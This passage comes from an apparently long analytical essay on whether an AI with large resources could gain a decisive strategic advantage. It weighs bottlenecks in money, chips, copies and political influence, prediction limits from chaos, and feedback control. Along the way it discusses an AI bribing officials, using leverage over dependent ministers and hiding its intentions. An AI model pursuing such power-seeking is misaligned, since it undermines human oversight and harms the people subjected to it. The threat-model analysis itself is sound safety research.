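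Baldwin seems right about where the burden of proof should lie, but Art's kind of bargain is more promising for an AI that has not chosen its goals. The AI only has to find someone who depends on it for one thing and controls something else. But it has to find a new counterpart for each bargain, and each one wants something different.

### Money

The forty billion dollars managed by the shipping company's AI can buy electricity, rented hardware, consultants' time and small companies more or less directly. Larger purchases usually also need somebody's permission. A data centre needs planning consent and a grid connection, a bank may ask where a large transfer came from, and a person or company has to sign because an AI cannot currently own property. Some things can't usefully be bought. A bribe may get an official to sign a document, but it doesn't make the official loyal, and if the payment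 becomes public it may lose more support than it gained.

Governments can also restrict what money can buy. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* describes US rules that make it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres. Such remote access had supplied nearly a quarter of China's computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have plenty of money, but their protection now comes partly from the large stock of chips they are believed to have bought before the change. This weakens the case for holding cash until the need is clear, because cash keeps its option value only while somebody is allowed to sell.

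Even in an open market, a large buyer raises the price. Suppose a part comes from only a few factories, and a 1% price increase raises supply by only 0.5%. A buyer who already takes the whole supply and wants twice as much must pay four times as much per unit, making the total bill eight times as large. In the short run, there may be no extra supply at any price. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* mentions turbine shortages that have pushed delivery estimates for some US data centres to 2030. A richer buyer can outbid others for earlier delivery, but this doesn't speed up deliveries overall.

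### Computing power

The AI can rent out its computing power for money, use it to run more copies of itself, or use it for research experiments. These uses compete, because a chip that is running copies is not testing a new training method. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple formula for the exchange between computing power and labour:

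$$\text{number of copies} = \frac{A\,K}{c},$$

where $K$ is the computing power available for running AIs, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $c$ is the amount of computing that one copy needs. If research doubles $A$, the same chips run twice as many copies. No other resource in the AI's possession grows this way without a purchase, which is one reason why computing power figures so heavily in worries about takeover.

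Computing power is not uniform. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that the chip in a microwave oven can't do the calculations that large AI models need, so a country's total chip output is a poor measure of its capacity for AI. Even some AI chips process long prompts well but generate answers poorly, because the two tasks have different memory requirements.

Rented hardware also stays under somebody else's control. A customer renting a hundred servers can easily replace them if the provider cancels the contract, but one renting a large share of the world's best chips has few alternatives, and providers and governments have more reason to ask what it is doing. Computing power can secure people's consent only through its other uses.

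### Copies

An AI with 200,000 copies of itself has 200,000 workers for anything a person could do from a desk. For physical work, or steps that legally require a licensed engineer or a company director, the copies have to persuade or pay people. The AI can easily add copies if the hardware is available, but each one tends to contribute less than the one before, because workers duplicate effort and wait for one another's results. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising total research effort to a power $\lambda$ of at most 1. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, ten times as much effort would produce improvements only about 3.2 times as fast.

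The copies also share their mistakes. Suppose the AI asks $n$ copies to estimate how a minister will react to a proposal and takes the average. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is only as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, two hundred thousand copies are worth about five independent judges, and another million copies would leave the figure at about five. The AI can reduce the correlation by giving its copies different information and instructions, but no instruction will reliably remove a blind spot that comes from their common training. This matters less for work that is easy to check, such as a program that either runs or doesn't, since one copy that gets it right is enough.

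If a tenth of the time a project takes goes on steps that only people can do, no number of AI copies can make the project more than ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research by separating progress in efficiency, which yields more research work from the same chips, from progress in capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks complement one another, work that only humans can do holds back the rest. An AI can buy more copies with money, but it needs research to get more capable ones, and it must then trust that they still share its goal.

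### Influence

Baldwin's argument fits influence best. Using influence outside its scope can exhaust it. A minister who relies on the shipping company's AI for advice about ports may do almost anything it recommends about them. If the AI starts to recommend generals for promotion, the minister may wonder why and begin to doubt its advice about ports too.

The AI may also misjudge how much influence it has. Guzzini describes politicians who win most of their battles only because they avoid the ones they would lose. An adviser whose recommendations always prevail may have been recommending what the minister already wanted. In another of Guzzini's examples, a sentry aims a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder is a soldier, he may stop because soldiers obey sentries, not because of the gun. The AI could learn little from records of past compliance about what would happen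 if it asked for something the minister didn't want to give.

Baldwin suggests a better measure, what the other party would have to give up if the relationship ended. If a competitor could supply equally good advice next week, the AI has very little hold on the minister, however often they talk, but it has considerable hold if the ministry has dismissed the people who used to do the work. It can then seek the kind of bargain Art described, but making the threat explicit gives the ministry a reason to rebuild its own staff.

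Influence also becomes harder to keep consistent as it spreads, because ministers in a dozen countries will have conflicting interests and some of them will share what they have been told. Of the political assets on Baldwin's list, a reputation for keeping promises probably transfers most easily from one setting to another, but it limits how its owner can use the others.

### When more of one input stops helping

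These limits matter most when the AI needs several things at once. A bottleneck is an input that is scarce and hard to replace, so that more of the other inputs adds little. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, which both start at 1:

$$\text{output} = \frac{2}{1/x + 1/y}.$$

If $x$ rises to 10 while $y$ stays at 1, output rises from 1 to about 1.82. If $x$ rises to 100, output is 1.98, and no amount of $x$ can take it above 2. The table compares this with other ways the inputs might combine.

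| How the inputs combine | Output with 10 times as much $x$ | With 100 times as much | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, like left and right shoes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| Ordinary average, each replaces the other freely | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

Economists summarise the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 in the first row, 0.5 in the second, 1 in the third and infinite in the last. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually caps output.

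But this cap assumes that $y$ is fixed. Suppose the AI has 10 units of $x$ and can exchange them for $y$ at a rate of ten to one. Trading away about 5 units raises output from 1.82 to about 2.31, which is above the cap. If it starts with 100 units of $x$, output can reach about 12.7 at the same exchange rate. A bottleneck therefore puts an absolute limit on a rich agent only if the scarce input is not for sale, or if its price rises fast enough as the agent buys. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about how readily other resources can be exchanged for the scarce input.

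In the short run, manufacturing is close to the first row of the table because its inputs are hard to replace. A chip, for example, is of little use without memory. Over several years, inputs become easier to replace because engineers can redesign the product around whatever is plentiful.

How far one resource can substitute for another in politics depends on whether the aim is to govern or to obstruct. A government needs officials who carry out its orders, soldiers who at least don't resist, and engineers who keep the power on, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Obstruction is easier because opponents of a law can stop it in committee, in court or in the final vote, whichever takes the least effort, so they can substitute one resource for another fairly freely. An AI might therefore be able to block many attempts to overrule it long before it could govern anything,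 but a decisive strategic advantage would require much more than blocking.

### Cheap power and scarce chips at Horinger

In October 2023, workers began clearing land at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, for data centres belonging to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity for the research group Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite photographs, used them to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. An AI that kept its intentions secret would still have trouble hiding the cooling equipment at its data centres from satellites.

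They estimate that the buildings in operation are equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

Electricity doesn't explain the gap, since China generated 2.4 times as much as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that because energy in China is practically free, its companies could put four or ten times as many chips together. This works up to a point. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, thinks it makes sense for a country with plenty of power to connect more chips and care less about how densely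 they fit. One Huawei system links 384 chips, while the comparable Nvidia system links 72.

Plentiful energy can also compensate for inefficient chips, but only if there are enough chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese data centre would need about 2.5 times as much power to do the same amount of computing. Horinger would need about 1.5 million of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, to match Colossus 2. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold only 907,000 of them to all its customers.

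Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans identifies high-bandwidth memory, which keeps the processor supplied with data, as the main limit on chip production. It estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory as domestic suppliers can offer Huawei, and will get about 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have roughly as much memory as Nvidia, but its computing output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's because its weaker processors would have become the bottleneck. An agent that spends money to remove one bottleneck may therefore gain little until it removes the next.

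American companies, by contrast, can get the chips but often have to wait for power, and new transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years to build. Each country has plenty of what the other lacks, and they would trade in an ordinary market, but US export controls prevent it. In this case, a rival's policy determines how much computing power a country can get for its other resources.

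Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost of Horinger's operating buildings at $6.4 billion. At that price, $40 billion would buy the shipping company's AI about six such sites, which together would have less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. To fill them, the AI would need more than half of the computing capacity that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and Huawei's existing customers are already short of chips. The AI would also have to wait, because a building at Horinger takes about two years to go from the start of its shell to nearly full operation.

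### Can skilled labour remove the bottlenecks?

Someone who believes in high fungibility can accept all this and still argue that most of these shortages are engineering problems. Only a fifth of the advanced memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable, and better engineering would raise that share. Huawei has already designed one chip around a more plentiful kind of memory, for the part of the work where speed of access matters less. SpaceX is looking into making its own turbine blades. In each case, skilled labour creates a substitute for something the company could not buy, and copies of an AI supply skilled labour. If a few hundred thousand copies can redesign the chip, improve the factory and negotiate with the suppliers, then far fewer things are impossible to obtain.

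*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how much research effort additional cognitive labour can produce. It treats research effort as a weighted geometric mean of cognitive labour and physical inputs, and gives labour a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. If physical inputs stay fixed, ten times as much cognitive labour produces about 5 times as much research effort, and a thousand times as much labour produces about 126 times as much. The model sets no upper limit on this growth.

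However, the spending share alone can't justify so strong a conclusion. A weighted harmonic mean with the same 70% share for labour fits today's spending equally well. Under that formula, ten times the labour gives 2.7 times the research effort, and even unlimited labour gives only 3.3 times. The two formulas give similar results for small changes from the present mix but diverge for enormous ones, such as those a sudden supply of copies would bring. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI labour could also replace some of the other things research now spends money on, which would raise the limit. It allows for delays of a few years before extra research effort leads to new technology.

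Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If labs shift strongly towards computing power when it becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the two must be fairly easy to substitute. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, so copies could make up for a shortage of chips. But ideas may need to be tested on models close in size to the largest ones, and each such test needs more computing power as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted these tests instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

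Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing. That assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. In their model, a lab can learn more from the same chips if its small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. They hold this predictive ability constant, but copies that were better than people at designing small experiments would loosen the bottleneck without buying anything.

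In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or the computing power used for training. Roughly, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and has been rising lately. They don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. They also warn that such an acceleration might be narrow, with AIs becoming much better at optimising AI research but not at other valuable work. An AI could then convert computing power into intelligence very efficiently and still be poor at using that intelligence to win ministers' votes or build working factories.

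Huawei's experience suggests that resources may not quickly close a gap in physical production. It has money, a supportive government and a large staff of skilled engineers, but Epoch AI still expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's engineers are removing bottlenecks while Nvidia's are improving their own chips. AI copies might work much faster than either company's engineers, but they would still have to wait for factory construction and for test chips to come back.

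With skilled labour, an AI can therefore obtain many more things, but often only after a delay, so it still has to anticipate what it will need. If the shipping company's AI will need another data centre in December 2028, and building one takes two years, it has to know this by December 2026.

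## How far ahead events can be predicted

An AI that has to order a data centre two years before it needs one is making a two-year forecast. How far ahead an event can be predicted depends largely on how fast small errors grow. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the minute decades ahead, but some other forecasts fail within two weeks, however much intelligence goes into them.

### The horizon formula

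Chaotic systems depend so sensitively on their initial conditions that two almost identical starting states soon lead to completely different results. If the gap between two states grows by the same proportion in each unit of time, an initial error of $\varepsilon_0$ becomes $\varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, where $\lambda$ is the growth rate. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches $\Delta$, the most that the forecaster can tolerate. The prediction horizon is the time this takes:

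$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

Suppose errors grow tenfold every week and a forecaster can see three weeks ahead. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds one week. Doubling the horizon to six weeks requires measurements a thousand times more precise, and doubling it again to twelve requires a further millionfold improvement. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes this pattern as logarithmic returns.

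The rate at which errors grow matters at least as much as the precision of the initial measurements, since halving that rate doubles how far ahead we can predict. Convection in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but the research group AI Impacts thinks forecast errors there are unlikely to grow noticeably in less than 100,000 years (*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos*, 2023). Chaos would therefore not limit forecasts of the mantle on human timescales. Similarly, knowing that a market or a parliament is chaotic tells us very little about how far ahead we can predict it unless we also know how fast forecast errors grow.

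### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger's example of a very short horizon is a simplified pinball table, which AI Impacts published as part of the same investigation. A ball bounces without friction among three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and at least $L$ = 5 cm from the next. Suppose the ball arrives a tiny distance $d$ to one side of its predicted path. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a surface tilted by at least $d/R$ from the expected angle. Reflection doubles this difference, so the real and predicted paths separate at an angle of at least $2d/R$. By the time the ball has crossed to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

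$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d.$$

The error grows about fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. At that point nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for just over three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, extends this to just under twelve. Still finer placement wouldn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more exact.

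Greater intelligence does little to extend how far ahead a pinball's path can be predicted. A student could trace the path with a ruler and compass, and a superintelligence could improve on the student's prediction only by building better cameras and smoother tables. Some people are still much better at pinball than others, because they catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that brings it back, so it seldom enters the part of the table where prediction fails.

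### Ten days of weather

The weather is a better test than pinball, because thousands of people have spent decades trying to predict it further ahead, and machine learning has recently given them a new method. Meteorologists usually consider a forecast useful as long as its map of departures from normal conditions has a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual map. In 2019, *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* put the practical limit at around 10 days and estimated that a tenfold reduction in initial errors would extend it by up to five days. In the horizon formula, that gain corresponds to errors doubling about every day and a half.

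The formula overstates how far ahead weather can be predicted, because it implies that every further tenfold improvement in precision would add another five days. Errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms, and they spread to larger scales, so each improvement adds less time than the one before. Suppose the first tenfold improvement added five days, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and so on. No amount of precision would then add more than ten days. Meteorologists call this finite limit the real butterfly effect.

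AI weather models, which learn from about 40 years of records, often forecast better than physics-based simulations, but they have extended the forecast horizon only a little. *Searth Transformer* (2026) reports useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns for 10.3 days, compared with 9 days for the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *FuXiWeather2* (2026) reports 9.75 days compared with 9.25. According to *WeatherNext 3* (2026), Google's new model gains about six hours over a predecessor released a little over a year earlier. That is faster than the earlier rate of about one day per decade, but still a small gain.

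*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. In physics-based simulations, tiny errors in the starting data grow explosively at first, but in the AI models they do not. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four recent models that forecast probabilities. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace it to training data that leave out small and fast events. A model trained this way learns the average effect of clouds on storms without following each cloud, so it avoids the errors that clouds would introduce. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather. Forecasts from the version that advances a day at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, while those from the version that advances an hour at a time stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

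Like the weather models, an AI trying to predict people could follow only coarse quantities, such as a party's share of the vote instead of each voter's mood. Weather forecasting is also a reason to be careful with claims about what is impossible. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would take around $10^{30}$ years of records. Models have since done it with far less, but the forecasting limit of about ten days has so far mostly held.

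Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, also challenge the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial data until an AI model's forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as small as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86%. With the most precise version of the method, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. They suggest that errors in small features may affect large weather patterns less than traditionally assumed.

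But Vonich and Hakim found these starting conditions by using the weather they were trying to predict, and nobody yet knows how to find them beforehand. Some of the adjustments also seem to have corrected the model's own faults. The adjustments reduced that model's four-day forecast errors by 62%, but reduced a different model's by 21%. The two-week limit may be less fundamental than is taught in textbooks, but forecasting a month ahead would still help little with decisions that must be made two years ahead, such as ordering a data centre.

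### What remains predictable

Beyond the horizon, a model can still produce realistic weather that is unrelated to the weather that actually follows. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for two simulated years. Several eventually produced impossible values, one after eight days. The most stable model, Aurora, generated plausible weather even when they started it from a picture of a cat. When they started it from the real weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June, it moved to June conditions within days, because it had learned the typical weather of June very well.

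Historical averages give a statistical forecast of what June will be like, and forecasters can sometimes improve on it slightly. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) predict the chance that a week three or four weeks ahead will fall into each of five ranges, for example from unusually cold to unusually warm. They score forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than historical averages and 1 means perfect. ECMWF's AI system averaged 0.03, and they doubled this by correcting its forecasts. In November 2025, their forecast gave early warning of a cold spell that hit the eastern United States in mid-December.

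A method that Judah Cohen helped develop led a live ECMWF forecasting contest. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models in the contest beat the historical averages at both three and four weeks ahead in the first season, and seven did in the next. ECMWF says the number of successful models continued to rise over the first year. Cohen told CBS News that "the accuracy is modest" (*MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts*).

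Modest accuracy can help an agent a lot if it makes the same kind of decision many times. If the shipping company's AI places 10,000 independent bets at even odds and has a 52% chance of winning each one, it is almost certain to finish ahead, but if it places only one bet, its chance is just 52%. Statistical forecasts therefore help an AI more with earning money from thousands of voyages than with a one-time confrontation. An agent can be excellent at gathering resources without having a comparable advantage in using them to gain control.

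### An AI chief executive against a human with AI advisers

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, base a wider argument on this loss of predictability. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and they accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI with long-term goals. But they doubt that such an AI would be far more powerful than everyone else, since its opponents would have AI too.

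Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term work. Other people can judge short-term work, such as a bridge design or computer code, when it is finished, but nobody can judge long-term work, such as a strategy for a company or a country, with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The firms have equally good engineering, so the AI firm can win only through better strategy.

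Some think a far more capable mind would have only a small strategic advantage. For events in the near future, extra data and reasoning produce much better forecasts. As the horizon lengthens, even the best forecast gets worse, until it does no better than a rule of thumb that anyone can apply. Past that point, even a mind a thousand times more capable could not improve on the rule. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock similarly advises people to spend their effort on questions of middling difficulty and skip those that a simple rule can answer or that nobody can.

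An AI chief executive would also need the board's trust. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the board can see whether the share grows. But the best argument for an AI chief executive's strategy might be a huge tree of moves and countermoves that no board member could check. The board would then have to follow the strategy blindly for years before learning whether it worked.

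Barak and Edelman's argument about horizons weakens Bostrom's scenario more than the version without a plan, because an AI that never relies on a long chain of predicted moves loses nothing when such chains become useless. But that AI has to win through short-term skills such as research, persuasion and hacking, which its opponents can also get from their own AIs. The outcome then depends on which side has more and better skills, and the argument doesn't show which side that would be.

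### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman argue that long-term decisions demand less intelligence. As evidence, they cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that compared Swedish men's scores on military service tests by occupation.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the average man |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
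| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Chief executives of the largest firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman say that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. They also doubt that firms paying so much are overlooking cleverer candidates.

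The table contains some evidence against them. Scores rise with firm size, and running a large firm presumably means planning further ahead and for more people. The gap between executives of the largest firms and lawyers is only a tenth of a point. The scores also reflect how people get into an occupation, not only what would make them good at it, because medical schools admit people largely on academic results and voters don't choose politicians that way.

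AI Impacts notes that the Swedish pattern would also arise if boards had to give up some intelligence to get more charisma, even though intelligence helps. Suppose a chief executive's ability is the sum of twelve independent and equally important traits, one of which is what the army tested. Someone three standard deviations above average in overall ability would then be expected to score only about 0.87 standard deviations above average on each trait, which is almost exactly the figure for the largest firms. Intelligence would still matter as much as each of the others, and an AI that had far more of it, or that combined high levels of all twelve, would outperform every candidate.

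The scores also come entirely from human beings. They can't show what happens well outside the range that the test covers.

### Premises that events have overtaken

When Barak and Edelman wrote, GPT-3 was a leading language model, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had succeeded mainly in games. They expected the learning signal to fade exponentially as tasks grew longer. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

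Developers have since found ways around much of this problem, at least for work that a computer can check. They start with a language model that already succeeds some of the time and reward it for completing whole tasks. Agents trained this way carry out long software projects and often notice and fix their own mistakes, so a wrong step does not necessarily make the project fail.

Another reassurance has weakened for the same reason. Barak and Edelman pointed out that GPT-3 did not fill its answers with repetitions of "blah", even though each repetition would make the next one easier to predict. Its training scored every word separately, so accepting a bad score early to get better ones later was not rewarded. Training that rewards the result of a whole task does reward that trade-off. The distinction between short-term and long-term AI has also become less clear, since a company that wants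 an agent to manage a month's work must let it pursue a goal for a month.

The central claim about falling returns still holds, because it concerns the world a strategist faces rather than how the strategist learned. An agent can test a program within minutes and go back to yesterday's version if it has broken something, but it can't return a parliament to an earlier state.

### Does the argument prove too much?

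People have achieved distant goals despite unpredictability. They run shipping lines through storms they can't foresee, and they have built companies and states that lasted for centuries, by finding the parts of the world that are regular enough to rely on. The argument that chaos would prevent an AI from achieving distant goals therefore needs the further premise that people have already found most of these regularities. Nobody has shown this, and continuing progress in science is evidence against it. But human success doesn't show that enough undiscovered regularities remain to give one agent control over all the others.

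Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people can. But they add in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that in some systems even the averages drift unpredictably. Other systems can settle into any of several patterns, depending on tiny differences at the start. A country that might end up with either a stable coalition or a civil war could be like this, and the average of those two outcomes would describe neither.

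The comparison with weather is also less apt for wealth and technology, because changes in them can last. Temperatures keep returning to their seasonal averages, so a warm week today doesn't help predict the temperature in ten years. Economic output, however, has grown for centuries without settling around any level, and inventions seldom disappear. An action that increases wealth or advances technology can therefore have lasting effects in a predictable direction, even if nobody can predict the details. This particularly supports gathering resources, because "capital will still be useful in ten years" is one of the safer long-range forecasts.

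A defender of Barak and Edelman can answer that anyone can use a trend like this. Extrapolating a growth rate takes no great intelligence, and the AI's rivals can invest too. The trend also describes the whole economy, not any one agent's share of it. A decisive strategic advantage is relative, so the AI needs to forecast its own share, which depends on what its competitors do.

Besides the Swedish scores, AI Impacts also questions Barak and Edelman's claim that people with narrow AI tools could effectively compete with a superintelligence. Heninger agrees with them about chaos but thinks such competition is unlikely to succeed. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself a hard task that greater intelligence helps with. On this view, chaos makes the gap in skill smaller than one might expect, but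 doesn't bring it close to zero.

### From pinball to parliaments

The limit on predicting pinball follows from geometry and quantum mechanics. The evidence for a limit on weather prediction comes from theory, simulation and decades of forecasts, but Vonich and Hakim's results have reopened the question of where the final limit lies. The evidence about people is much thinner. AI Impacts reports that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, typically on a timescale of less than a second, but can also behave regularly. Nobody knows how far this chaos affects the behaviour of a whole person.

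If it does, the shipping company's AI could not rehearse a conversation on an exact simulation of a minister's brain, because the simulation and the minister would diverge almost at once. This would rule out that extreme form of manipulation, but not ordinary forms, which don't require such a simulation. The minister's secretary can probably predict the minister's response to most requests without one.

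Chaos is an analogy when applied to markets, politics and wars, and Barak and Edelman say they don't mean that these systems meet the formal definition. Traders who discover a pattern in a market act on it, and their trades remove it, which makes markets hard to predict in a way the weather isn't. There is no calculation of how fast errors grow in politics, as there is for pinball, so nobody can use the formula to work out how far ahead political events can be predicted.

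The record of human forecasters suggests that skill increases how far ahead people can predict more in politics than it would in pinball. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses Tetlock's tournaments, in which ordinary people forecast events such as whether a president would leave office by a given date. The best, known as superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. If errors grew exponentially at a fixed rate, predicting three times as far ahead would take vastly more precise knowledge of the starting situation, which the superforecasters didn't have. They even beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. Their advantage came largely from weighing evidence better, and an AI might weigh it better still.

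In Tetlock's earlier study of long-term political forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. They argued that no one could have foreseen the twentieth century, which would have been very different had Hitler, Stalin and Mao been born female. But they thought war was different, and compared it to poker, where the outcome is uncertain but good moves reliably improve a player's chances. If so, an AI could be a much better general than any human and still be unable to predict who would win.

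### When there is no shortcut

Even perfect measurements would not make everything predictable in time to be useful. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, so that learning its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of computation. Astronomers do have a shortcut for eclipses, which they can calculate without following every hour in between. But in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, an observer who knows the rules and the starting grid exactly must still run some patterns to find out what they do.

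Extra resources help more against this limit than against chaos, where a million times more precision makes only a few more bounces predictable. If the rules and starting state of an irreducible process are known, a computer that simulates it a million times faster than it runs can compute a million seconds of it in one second. An AI with large data centres would therefore have a real advantage over a rival with one laptop, provided that the process was simple enough to simulate exactly.

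*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that the computation needed for exact simulation grows exponentially, so forecasters have to use simplified models, whose errors accumulate. But simplified forecasts can still be possible when a system is chaotic or computationally irreducible, meaning that its exact outcome can be found only by simulating every step. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and nobody has proved that elections or wars lack similar shortcuts.

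The limit is strictest when the AI has to predict other powerful computers. If a rival makes its decisions by running a long calculation on a data centre as large as the AI's own, and the calculation has no shortcut, the AI cannot finish a copy of it before the rival does. It might still guess the answer from the rival's habits and interests, as people do with one another. As more governments and companies hand decisions to large AI systems, more of what the shipping company's AI needs to predict will depend on such calculations.

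## How feedback can replace prediction, and where it fails

An agent that cannot forecast events two years ahead may still keep them on course if it notices and corrects errors while they are small. Ship captains cannot foresee every current, so they check their position, adjust the heading, and check again. Control engineers call this feedback, meaning that each action depends on the latest observation rather than on a sequence fixed in advance. With feedback, the horizon formula matters mainly for the time between corrections, which can be short even on a long voyage.

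### An error that doubles

Suppose a system's error, meaning its distance from where the controller wants it, doubles at every step. Each step also adds a fresh disturbance $w_t$ of at most 1 in either direction, and the controller can subtract a correction $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + w_t - u_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 1.$$

If an error doubles at each step, an initial error of 1 grows to 1,024 after ten steps without correction. A controller with a fixed plan could cancel this growth if it had measured the initial error exactly, but it could not plan for unpredictable later disturbances. If each step adds a disturbance of up to 1, these can build up to an error of 1,023 over the ten steps. A controller that sees the exact error at each step and immediately subtracts twice that amount leaves only the newest disturbance, so the error never exceeds 1, even though the controller cannot predict any of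 the disturbances.

If observations arrive $d$ steps late, the controller can cancel everything up to its last observation, but later disturbances have been doubling in the meantime. The largest possible error is then

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^d = 2^{d+1} - 1,$$

which is 15 for a delay of three steps and 2,047 for a delay of ten. A delay in acting does the same damage as a delay in seeing. If the news is instant but an order takes three steps to carry out, the bound is also 15.

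Delay matters much less when errors grow slowly, as the same calculation shows for other growth rates.

| Growth of the error per step | No delay | 3 steps late | 10 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| Doubling | 1 | 15 | 2,047 |
| Fivefold | 1 | 156 | 12.2 million |

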